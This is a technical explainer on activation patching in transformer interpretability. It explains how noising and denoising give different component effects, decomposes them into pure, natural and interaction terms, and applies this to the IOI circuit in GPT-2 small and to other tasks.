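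Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of the model's predictions, on a task that GPT-2 small solves with 91.6% accuracy. Wu and colleagues would call that a failure to find anything, and they report figures around 85% from their own work on another model. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the other fact's answer, and it would probably not generalize to further facts.

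The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and also reversed about 4% of predictions in the MLP, compared with 70% in the residual stream. Both groups conclude that the model does not store the position of the names in the layer 8 MLP. They disagree about what a successful patch along a direction like $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ would mean, and about which test should rule it out. Requiring high accuracy on new examples would exclude weak results like the 4.2%, but not the toy network's suspect patch, which gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues accept this and regard the network as having two valid descriptions of the same computation. Makelov and colleagues have the better case for claims about what the network does on ordinary inputs, since the second neuron is zero on all such inputs.

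### Checks to run

The most direct check is to measure how far the patched activations lie from ordinary ones. A convenient measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of activations from unpatched runs. It counts a deviation as large if ordinary activations vary little in that direction. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds this check into a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patched activations that lie far out and treats them as probably harmless if the effect on the score is small and as suspect if it is large.

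A head's output copied whole from another prompt is an activation the model produces normally, so measuring the distance at that output won't reveal a conflict with the current prompt's other activations. The conflict can appear in the residual stream after the head or in the inputs to later layers. The distances measured there need to be compared with those of unpatched activations that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

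A large distance from ordinary activations is a reason to look more closely at a patch, but it does not prove that the patch is deceptive. In the toy network, all ordinary activations lie on the line $(x, 0, x)$. The honest patch of the third neuron produces $(1, 0, 5)$, which is about 2.8 from the line. The deceptive patch produces $(3, 2, 1)$, which is closer, at about 2.4.

Grant and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a deviation matters. They fit a low-dimensional plane through the ordinary activations of the intended class that are nearest to the patched one, then add the part of the patched activation that lies outside the plane to many ordinary activations. If the outputs barely change, they count the deviation as harmless. This test can also fail. When the intended value is 5, the deceptive patch differs from the ordinary activation $(5, 0, 5)$ by $(-2, 2, -4)$, which has no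 effect on the output, so the patch would pass the test.

Checking downstream components catches some of what these measures miss. If later neurons are active in the patched run but inactive in both unpatched runs, the patch may have opened a new route, as with unit 3 and the dormant neuron above. For attention heads, one can compare attention patterns, as Zhang and Nanda did with the name movers. When patching along a direction, it helps to patch the whole component as well. A larger effect from the direction alone is a reason for caution.

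A final check is to repeat the experiment with a different kind of replacement. A reasonable minimum is to use a matched prompt and either mean or resampled values, then compute the rank correlation between the resulting lists of components. The replacements should remove the same information as far as possible. Otherwise, the lists may disagree only because the experiments test different things, as when name movers appeared or vanished depending on which name changed. Components that stay near the top under every replacement, like heads 3.0 and 3.6 in the docstring task, are the safer findings. If a component appears only with zeros or only with noise, the first explanation to consider is that the replacement itself produced the result. The same checks apply to mixtures of two activations, which are often values that neither prompt would produce.

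## Measuring what one component contributes

Even with a well-chosen replacement activation, patching one component generally does not isolate its effect, because the result also depends on what the rest of the model is processing. This is why the invented head H had different effects under denoising and noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues worked out where such differences come from and measured them in real models.

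### Why every component has a bypass

A head's output reaches later layers only as one term in a sum. Let $h$ be the head's output and $r$ everything else in the residual stream just after its attention layer, that is, the stream that entered the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. Later layers receive only the total, so the metric $Y$ is some function $\Psi$ of it:

$$Y = \Psi(r + h).$$

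For an MLP layer, $r$ is the stream that the MLP reads and then adds to. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run a layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so a head's $r$ also includes the MLP's output.

Patching any head or MLP changes $h$ but not $r$, because layers add to the stream and never overwrite it. An experimenter can remove the bypass only by patching the whole stream after some layer, at every token position. The patched run then continues exactly as the other prompt's run did, so the experiment can't measure what any single component contributes.

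The same structure arises in medicine. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) examines when experiments can determine an effect along some paths through a causal graph while the other paths behave as if nothing had changed. One of its examples is the AIDS drug AZT. In the paper's model, AZT can cause pneumonia, pneumonia leads to treatment with antibiotics, and all three affect survival. We might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received antibiotics as though they had never taken AZT. Answering this requires considering two pneumonia states for the same patient. The direct harm from pneumonia depends on the patient's state with AZT, while the prescription depends on the pneumonia, if any, that the patient would have had without AZT.

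Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because its value differs between the two routes, like the testimony of a witness who recants. They prove that experiments cannot determine the effect when a recanting witness is present, because two causal models can predict the same result for every possible experiment but different values for the effect.

During noising, the later layers receive the earlier layers' clean values through paths that bypass the patched head, and their corrupted values through the head itself. This makes the earlier layers a "recanting witness", a variable that takes different values along different paths in the same run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore suspect that patching doesn't isolate a component's contribution.

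The theorem concerns a difficulty that arises because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without AZT. Language models don't have this difficulty, since anyone can run a model on both prompts and compute every quantity involved. But they do share the underlying structure. Later layers receive two versions of the same information and may combine them to produce effects that neither version would produce alone. Avin and colleagues mention that their problem doesn't arise in linear models. Likewise, if later layers only added up what they received, the two contributions would stay separate.

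### Four outcomes and three effects

Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, and $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ the component's activations on them. One pair of prompts gives four values of the metric.

| | Component's activation from the corrupted prompt | Component's activation from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | $Y(a')$, corrupted run | $Y(a', M(a))$, denoising |
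| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | $Y(a, M(a'))$, noising | $Y(a)$, clean run |

Moving from left to right changes only the component. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change along the upper row, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change along the lower row:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).$$

The interaction (INT) is the difference between the two changes:

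$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a').$$

If we add PIE to INT, the terms $Y(a', M(a))$ and $Y(a')$ cancel and NIE remains, so

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

This decomposition predates its use on transformers. In *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, VanderWeele (2013) showed that the effect researchers often treat as indirect splits into a pure part and an interactive part. The third part of the total effect $Y(a) - Y(a')$ is the pure direct effect, $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, which measures the effect through paths that bypass the component when the component lacks its clean activation.

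Take a head with these invented values:

- $Y(a') = 0$
- $Y(a', M(a)) = 2$
- $Y(a, M(a')) = 3$
- $Y(a) = 3.3$

Denoising gives a PIE of 2 and noising gives an NIE of 0.3, so INT is −1.7. The pure direct effect is 3, and the three parts add up to the total effect, 2 + 3 − 1.7 = 3.3. The head raises the metric by 2 when the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt, but by only 0.3 when the rest runs on the clean prompt, where the other components already bring the metric to 3. The head's share of the total effect is therefore 61% when measured by denoising and 9% when measured by noising.

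The rule of thumb that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency, which Nadaf's library also uses, is safe only if the state of the other components is specified. The toy head is nearly unnecessary when everything else is clean, but the model might still need it if the other components failed too.

Papers use different names for these effects, so it is best to check the formula. Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what is called PIE here. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the clash by calling the two quantities the pure and the total natural indirect effect. Under the definitions used here, Vig and colleagues' neuron experiments and Meng and colleagues' tracing both measured PIE. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that INT has been present in every activation patching study, but by their own definitions this is true only of noising.

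### Is PIE the real effect?

The word "pure" suggests that PIE is the component's true effect and that INT is a contamination. Vaidvanathan and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that INT inflates or deflates the noising estimate. PIE does include only effects that pass through the component, because the bypass keeps its corrupted values throughout.

The experimenter chooses which prompt counts as the baseline. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" exchanges the values of PIE and NIE and reverses their signs, but leaves INT unchanged. When the two prompts are ordinary IOI sentences with the names exchanged, nothing in the model makes either one the baseline. It is therefore safer to describe PIE as the component's effect in corrupted surroundings and NIE as its effect in clean surroundings. If the two differ, the component's effect depends on its surroundings, and a better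 measurement would not give a single value.

The replacement activation must also be the same in both directions. If noising uses a mean while denoising starts from an ordinary corrupted run, NIE minus PIE includes the effect of that mismatch as well as interaction. Even in a model whose later layers only add up their inputs, the two effects would differ on any prompt where the mean differs from $M(a')$.

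### The heads of the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair had the same template but three unrelated names. The values below are averages in units of logit difference, and the ranks order all 144 of the model's heads from most positive to most negative.

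| Head | Group | PIE | PIE rank | NIE | NIE rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.309 | 5 | 0.177 | 15 | −0.132 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.257 | 6 | 0.110 | 21 | −0.146 |
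| 9.7 | Backup | 0.154 | 9 | 0.336 | 11 | 0.181 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.126 | 11 | 0.052 | 29 | −0.074 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 | −0.100 |
| 11.9 | Backup | 0.030 | 16 | 0.045 | 33 | 0.015 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.361 | 142 | −0.359 | 141 | 0.002 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 143 | −0.828 | 143 | 0.021 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |
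| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 7 | 0.960 | 4 | 0.706 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 8 | 0.991 | 3 | 0.794 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.127 | 10 | 0.505 | 6 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.544 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | −0.012 | 129 | 0.172 | 16 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | −0.142 | 139 | 0.181 | 14 | 0.322 |
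| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| 5.9 | Induction | 0.006 | 32 | 0.380 | 9 | 0.374 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.001 | 52 | 0.443 | 8 | 0.442 |
| 5.8 | Induction | 0.001 | 59 | 0.106 | 22 | 0.106 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | −0.008 | 123 | 0.059 | 26 | 0.067 |

Head 9.9 behaves like the toy head. Patching its clean output into a run that otherwise contains only Anna, Tom and Paul introduces "Mary" and raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing the same output from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because other heads also copy "Mary" and some of them take over when a name mover fails. The drop is slightly smaller, at 0.237, when the replacement is a mean over three-name prompts.

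Head 5.5, an induction head that signals the repetition of "John", shows the opposite pattern. Noising the head causes a drop of 1.082, the second largest of all. Denoising it restores the signal but has almost no effect (0.020), because the corrupted prompt contains neither "John" to avoid nor "Mary" to copy.

The two effects of head 9.6 have opposite signs. Its clean output helps in the corrupted run, but removing that output from the clean run improves the model's performance by 0.473. Later heads may overcompensate for the loss, though we can't tell from these numbers alone.

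### What each ranking misses

Only four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.10 and 10.0) are in the top ten by both measures. Every other head in either top ten also belongs to the circuit, so both top tens consist of circuit heads, but mostly different ones.

A researcher who knew nothing about the circuit and selected the 26 heads ranked highest by NIE would find 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, missing name mover 9.6, both negative name movers and half of the backup heads. Selecting by PIE instead would find 14. It would include all three name movers and seven of the eight backup heads, but miss every duplicate-token and previous-token head, three of the four induction heads, and head 8.6, which has the largest NIE of all.

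Part of the loss comes from ranking by signed values. A head with a strongly negative effect also matters to the behaviour, and ranking by absolute size would restore heads 9.6, 10.7, 11.2 and 11.10 to the NIE selection. It would be little help in recovering heads whose effect is near zero in the chosen direction.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the weakness of noising to the counterfactual idea of causation, on which something is a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. This idea works poorly when an effect has several causes, each sufficient alone, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case where either of two components is enough.

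### Interaction as curvature

Later layers receive only the sum $r + h$, so the size of INT depends on the shape of the function $\Psi$. Let $\delta_M = M(a) - M(a')$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, let $\delta_B$ be the corresponding change in the bypass, and let $z'$ be the stream in the corrupted run. The four outcomes are the values of $\Psi$ at $z'$, $z' + \delta_M$, $z' + \delta_B$ and $z' + \delta_M + \delta_B$, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

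To find INT, Vaidvanathan and colleagues let both changes take effect gradually:

$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B), \qquad 0 \le s, t \le 1.$$

1. PIE is the change in $g$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 with $t = 0$. NIE is the same change with $t = 1$.
2. Each of these changes is the integral of the slope of $g$ in the $s$ direction.
3. INT is therefore the integral of how much that slope differs between $t = 1$ and $t = 0$.
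4. That difference is itself an integral over $t$, of the rate at which the slope changes as the bypass moves from corrupted to clean.

The result is

$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial t\,\partial s}\, dt\, ds = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B ,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram. The formula is exact if $\Psi$ is twice continuously differentiable, as it is in transformers built from softmax, the usual smooth activation functions and layer normalisation.

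To see which kind of curvature matters, suppose the component changes a number $z_1$ from 0 to 1 and the bypass changes another number $z_2$ from 0 to 1.

| $\Psi$ | $Y(a')$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a)$ | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $z_1 z_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
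| $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The function in the second row requires both signals, and the one in the third requires either. The fourth function is curved, but each signal contributes separately, so INT is zero. Curvature produces interaction only when it couples the component with its bypass.

INT is zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the effects of the two changes are additive, as in the first and last rows. If the component is the same on both prompts, PIE and NIE are also zero, so this pair of prompts can't be used to measure the component's effect.

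The three circuit heads in layer 11 nearly meet the second condition. Only one MLP layer, the final normalisation and the linear map to the logits follow them, and none of the three has an INT above 0.021. Head 9.9, with two more layers after it, has an INT of −2.281.

The formula also gives a bound:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\| .$$

The maximum is over the parallelogram, and the last factor is the strongest curvature of $\Psi$ in any direction there. That factor is hard to compute in a transformer, so the bound is mainly useful for designing prompts. If the component and the bypass both change little, the interaction can be large only if the curvature is extreme. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads towards their corrupted values and found that INT changed roughly in proportion to the distance, decreasing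 for head 9.9 and increasing for head 8.6.

A small change in the component isn't enough by itself to reduce INT as a share of the effect, because PIE and NIE also shrink roughly in proportion to $\delta_M$. The bypass has to stay nearly the same. Closely matched prompts can achieve this because they change little else in the model.

### How often noising and denoising agree

To compare whole rankings, Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between the heads' average NIE and average PIE. A value of 1 means both measures put the heads in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. They patched every head instead of using faster gradient-based approximations.

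| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.989 |
| IOI in GPT-2 small, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.826 |
| Greater-than | 0.517 |
| IOI in GPT-2 small, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The direction of patching hardly affects the results on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The two IOI results come from the same model and task, so the difference between them is due to the corrupted prompt alone.

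Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The greater-than task fits this explanation poorly. Its corrupted prompt changes only the last two digits of a year, about as small a change as making a singular noun plural, yet the correlation is only 0.517. Similar wording is evidently not enough, and by the curvature formula the correlation depends on how far the activations move and whether later layers combine the changes.

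A rank correlation also gives every head equal weight. If most of a model's heads have almost no effect, their order is close to arbitrary and can lower the correlation. The number of top heads that the two rankings share is therefore a useful check. For IOI with three unrelated names, the rankings share four of their top ten heads, so the disagreement extends to the heads that matter most.

Even when the two rankings agree closely, both may miss components. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, both measures would have missed the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads if the altered prompt had swapped the names. These heads have a large natural indirect effect (NIE) when the altered prompt uses three unrelated names, because that prompt removes the repetition they detect.

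### Models in which interaction rarely appears

Researchers often test localisation methods on models whose mechanism they know in advance. Several benchmarks use models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short human-written programs into transformer weights. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, INT is very small in these compiled models.

Compiled models are built largely from piecewise linear functions, which consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. INT is zero if all four outcomes fall on the same piece, but it can be nonzero if they fall on different pieces. For example, with the inputs used above, $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both signals are present and 0 otherwise, so INT is 1.

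Where INT is negligible, noising and denoising give nearly the same effects, so a method can do well without being tested on the conflict that arises on IOI. Success in such cases is weak evidence that the method will find backup heads, or heads that depend on others, in a trained language model.

### The spread behind the averages

The averages for the IOI heads are precise. For head 9.9, the mean PIE over 1,000 pairs is 2.575, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 0.073. This interval measures only the uncertainty of the mean, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and not how much the effect varies from one prompt to another.

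Multiplying the half-width by $\sqrt{1000}/1.96 \approx 16.1$ recovers the standard deviation over pairs.

| Quantity | Mean | 95% interval | Standard deviation over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE of 9.9 | 2.575 | ± 0.073 | about 1.18 |
| NIE of 9.9 | 0.294 | ± 0.037 | about 0.60 |
| PIE of 5.5 | 0.020 | ± 0.016 | about 0.26 |
| NIE of 5.5 | 1.082 | ± 0.034 | about 0.55 |

The standard deviation of head 9.9's NIE across prompts is about twice its mean. Noising the head lowers the logit difference on average, but if the values are roughly normally distributed, it would improve the model's performance on about three prompts in ten.

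For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE exceeds the absolute value of its mean. Judging by the published intervals, the exceptions are the name movers 9.9 and 9.6 and the two negative name movers. The count overstates the variability, because many of the 22 have a mean near zero, which almost any spread would exceed. Head 10.0 is more informative, because its mean PIE is 0.821 and its standard deviation is still larger, at about 1.05.

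INT also varies across prompts, and its average can hide this. If INT is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is zero. From an average INT near zero, we can therefore conclude only that the two directions agree on average.

### Reporting the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues concluded that researchers should report INT rather than try to remove it. Switching to PIE avoids the term but misses heads that depend on others. Patching a group of heads as a single unit introduces further interactions among them. Full control would require testing every combination of components, which is infeasible for large models. They propose using INT as a diagnostic, because its size and sign show where a conclusion depends on the prompt or a ranking is likely to miss something.

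They take this attitude from epidemiology. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that a term often treated as a nuisance can describe a real process. In one of their examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. This is interaction, because the inflammation heals if the reflux stops and so can do harm only while its cause is present. When high radiation causes infertility by damaging the gonads, the effect is a pure indirect effect, because the damage lasts after the exposure ends. A doctor would want to know which case applies, since removing the cause helps only in the first.

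Head 5.5 resembles the inflammation because its signal matters only while the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. But Ikram and VanderWeele's examples all involve positive interaction, so they don't readily apply to a head like 9.9, whose contribution shrinks when the rest of the model is processing that prompt.

In the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe three patterns:

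- Name movers and most backup heads have a negative INT, consistent with several heads doing the same work.
- Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have a positive INT and a PIE near zero. The S-inhibition heads come close to this pattern.
- Negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT, so they do less harm when the rest of the model is clean.

The patterns fit the known roles fairly well, but they wouldn't be enough to discover those roles. Only five of the eight backup heads have a clearly negative INT, and the name movers they back up have one too. The sign also doesn't predict which backup heads respond when the name movers fail.

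The case study could check INT against known roles only because Wang and colleagues had already identified them, partly by knocking out groups of heads. No other published circuit had roles identified this way. Wang and colleagues also drew their replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, so the labels and the INT values are not fully independent evidence. The heads in GPT-2 small fall into fairly distinct groups, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn against assuming this of other models. If the same heads share several functions, an INT value may mix several relationships and have no simple meaning.

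GPT-2 may also be unusually redundant. Its developers probably trained it with dropout, which switches off random activations and so encourages redundancy. The rank correlations come from several models, including Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, but all of them are far smaller than current systems. The correlations show that the two directions can disagree in trained transformers, but the typical size of INT in a frontier model remains unknown.

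### Running both directions

Running both directions doubles the number of patched runs, and INT then requires only a subtraction. It is best to compute INT for each pair and then report the mean, confidence interval and spread. Comparing the separate intervals of NIE and PIE is less informative, because both come from the same prompts and may be correlated.

The possible readings below are starting points for further tests.

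| Result | Example | Possible reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE and NIE nearly equal | 11.10 | The effect depends little on the rest of the model, for these prompts | Repeat with a different corrupted prompt |
| PIE much larger in size | 9.9 | Other components do the same work or take over | Patch the component together with likely substitutes |
| NIE much larger in size | 5.5 | The component needs other clean information, or the corrupted prompt leaves its signal nothing to act on | Use a corrupted prompt that keeps more of the context |
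| Opposite signs | 9.6 | The surroundings determine whether the component helps or hurts | Compare later components' outputs in the patched and unpatched runs |
| Both near zero | – | The component has no role here, its activation barely changes, or its effects cancel across prompts | Measure $\lVert\delta_M\rVert$ and look at individual prompts |

These interpretations assume the same metric throughout, because the size of INT depends on the metric's scale. An experimenter who can run only one direction should choose it based on the research question. A component that scores near zero in one direction should remain a candidate until the experimenter has run the other, and a negative INT is a good reason to patch the component again together with others.

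## Measuring several components together

Researchers usually measure heads one at a time and then treat the highest-scoring ones as a set, which they describe as a circuit or knock out as a group. This assumes that the effect of patching a set is close to the sum of its members' effects. The assumption can fail badly. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads does less damage to IOI than ablating 26 of them. (To ablate or knock out a group here means to noise all its members at once.)

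### Two heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, produce a behaviour whose metric is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. The experimenter noises A alone, then B alone, then both.

| | Metric, neither noised | A noised | B noised | Both noised | Effect of A | Effect of B | Joint effect | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

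If either head is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one alone has no effect, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time would discard both. If the behaviour needs both heads, removing either one has an effect of 1, so the single effects add up to 2, even though removing both together has an effect of only 1.

The cross-interaction (xINT) is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave out. Let $Y(\emptyset)$ be the metric in the clean run and $Y(A,B)$ the metric with both heads noised. Then

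$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(A,B)\big] - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B).$$

This is also the change in A's effect when B is disabled. If either head alone is enough for the behaviour, noising A has an effect of 0 while B works and 1 once B is disabled. If the behaviour needs both heads, A's effect falls from 1 to 0, because disabling B has already broken the behaviour.

The sign of xINT is easy to misread because xINT subtracts in the opposite order from INT. INT is a component's effect in clean surroundings minus its effect in corrupted ones. Redundant heads tend to have a negative INT and a positive xINT.

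### Sets of any size

Vaidvanathan and colleagues extend the decomposition to larger sets. Let $D(S)$ be the drop in the metric when the experimenter noises exactly the components in a set $S$. For a single component, this drop is its NIE. The joint effect of $S$ is then

$$D(S) = \sum_{i \in S} D(\{i\}) + \sum_{U \subseteq S,\; |U| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(U),$$

where the cross-interaction of a group $U$ adds and subtracts the drops for all groups $V$ that it contains:

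$$\text{xINT}(U) = \sum_{V \subseteq U} (-1)^{|U|-|V|}\, D(V).$$

The equation can be proved by counting how often each drop occurs on the right-hand side. The drop for any group smaller than $S$ occurs equally often with a plus and a minus, so it cancels, and only $D(S)$ remains. This argument doesn't depend on the network, so the equation is true of any model and any metric, but it can't be used to predict a joint effect that nobody has measured.

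For 10 components, the right-hand side has 10 single effects, 45 terms for pairs, 120 for triples, and so on, up to one for all ten together. Of these 1,023 terms, 1,013 are cross-interactions. Computing them all takes 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts, including the unpatched run. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives $2^n$ as the general number of forward passes needed for a complete causal account of $n$ components. That is about 67 million passes for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

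Measuring pairs of components can miss an effect, just as measuring single components can. If any one of three heads suffices for a behaviour, noising one or two of them changes nothing. All the single effects and pairwise cross-interactions are therefore zero, and the term for the triple equals the whole joint effect of 1.

Treating each group as one component takes less computation. With two groups, the decomposition has only three terms, however many heads the groups contain.

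### Ablating the circuit and ablating everything

Vaidvanathan and colleagues applied this to the IOI circuit, with the 26 circuit heads as one group and the other 118 as the second. They used the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for the single heads and patched each head at every token position.

| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 26 | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
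| Everything outside the circuit | 118 | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All heads | 144 | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

If the effects of the groups were additive, ablating all heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The cross-interaction between the groups is −2.52, which brings the total to 3.67 and matches the measured 3.68 up to rounding. Ablating all heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention that Shi and colleagues made a related observation in 2024, when they knocked out connections between components instead of heads.

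The cross-interaction reverses the effect of the 118 outside heads. While the circuit is intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit is ablated, their effect is 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08. Ablating them as well then *raises* the logit difference by 1.08, which means that they were pushing the model towards "John".

Wang and colleagues measured an average clean logit difference of 3.56 on a larger sample of IOI sentences. If the average on these pairs is similar, ablating the circuit lowers it to about −1.2, a clear preference for the wrong name, and ablating all the heads lowers it to about zero. The heads outside the circuit still receive a prompt in which "John" occurs twice, and some of them may favour the more frequent name. This is a guess, because the experiment treats all 118 of these heads as a block.

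The 4.75 includes both the circuit's contribution and the damage that the remaining heads do when they run without the circuit.

### Cancellation inside the circuit

The single effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66, compared with a joint effect of 4.75. Assuming that the single and joint patches covered the same token positions, the cross-interactions within the circuit add up to −0.91. We can split the single effects further into their pure and interactive parts:

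$$4.75 \approx \underbrace{3.51}_{\text{sum of PIE}} + \underbrace{2.15}_{\text{sum of INT}} - \underbrace{0.91}_{\text{sum of xINT}} .$$

The pairwise measurements show that the −0.91 is what remains after much larger terms cancel, so an error of about a fifth is less tolerable than it might seem.

The four S-inhibition heads depend on the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads for information about the repeated name. All 36 pairs between these groups have negative cross-interactions, which sum to −3.49. The largest is between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Noising head 8.6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and noising head 5.5 alone lowers it by 1.082, for a total of 2.296. Noising both lowers it by only 1.793, because noising head 5.5 leaves head 8.6 with less signal to pass on.

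All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, which sum to +2.62. Noising head 10.7 improves performance by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when head 8.6 is ablated. For head 11.10, the improvement drops from 0.83 to 0.41. These two negative name movers do harm only to the extent that S-inhibition works, presumably because it directs their attention to "Mary" just as it directs the name movers' attention. A positive cross-interaction can therefore mean either that two components are redundant or that one component's harm depends on the other, as it does here. The signs of the single effects help distinguish these cases.

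Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a clearer case of overlap in the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues had earlier described the early MLPs mostly as a chain, with each relying on those before it. In a pure chain, all the pairwise cross-interactions should be negative, because ablating one MLP removes part of the next one's input. Most were negative, but two were positive. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, while ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. MLPs 2 and 3 also had a positive cross-interaction (+0.134). This suggests that MLP 2 partly duplicates the function of its neighbours, so ablating one MLP at a time understates the group's contribution. The pattern was the same whether the ablations used mean values or values from matched prompts.

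### When the name movers fail

To see which of the eight backup heads stand in for the name movers, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each backup head before and after ablating all three name movers. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, is included for comparison. The values are in units of logit difference.

| Head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated | Change (xINT) |
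|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John", lowers its logit | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
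| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John", raises its logit | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 | +1.52 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers hardly respond. Head 10.2 takes over most clearly, although it doesn't behave like a name mover. Head 11.2 switches from harming the model's performance to helping it.

Head 10.7 changes the most, by more than all eight backup heads combined (about 1.06), although such changes don't add up exactly to the recovery. Much of the resilience that seems to come from backup heads taking over may therefore come from head 10.7 no longer doing harm. Wang and colleagues had also noticed this reversal.

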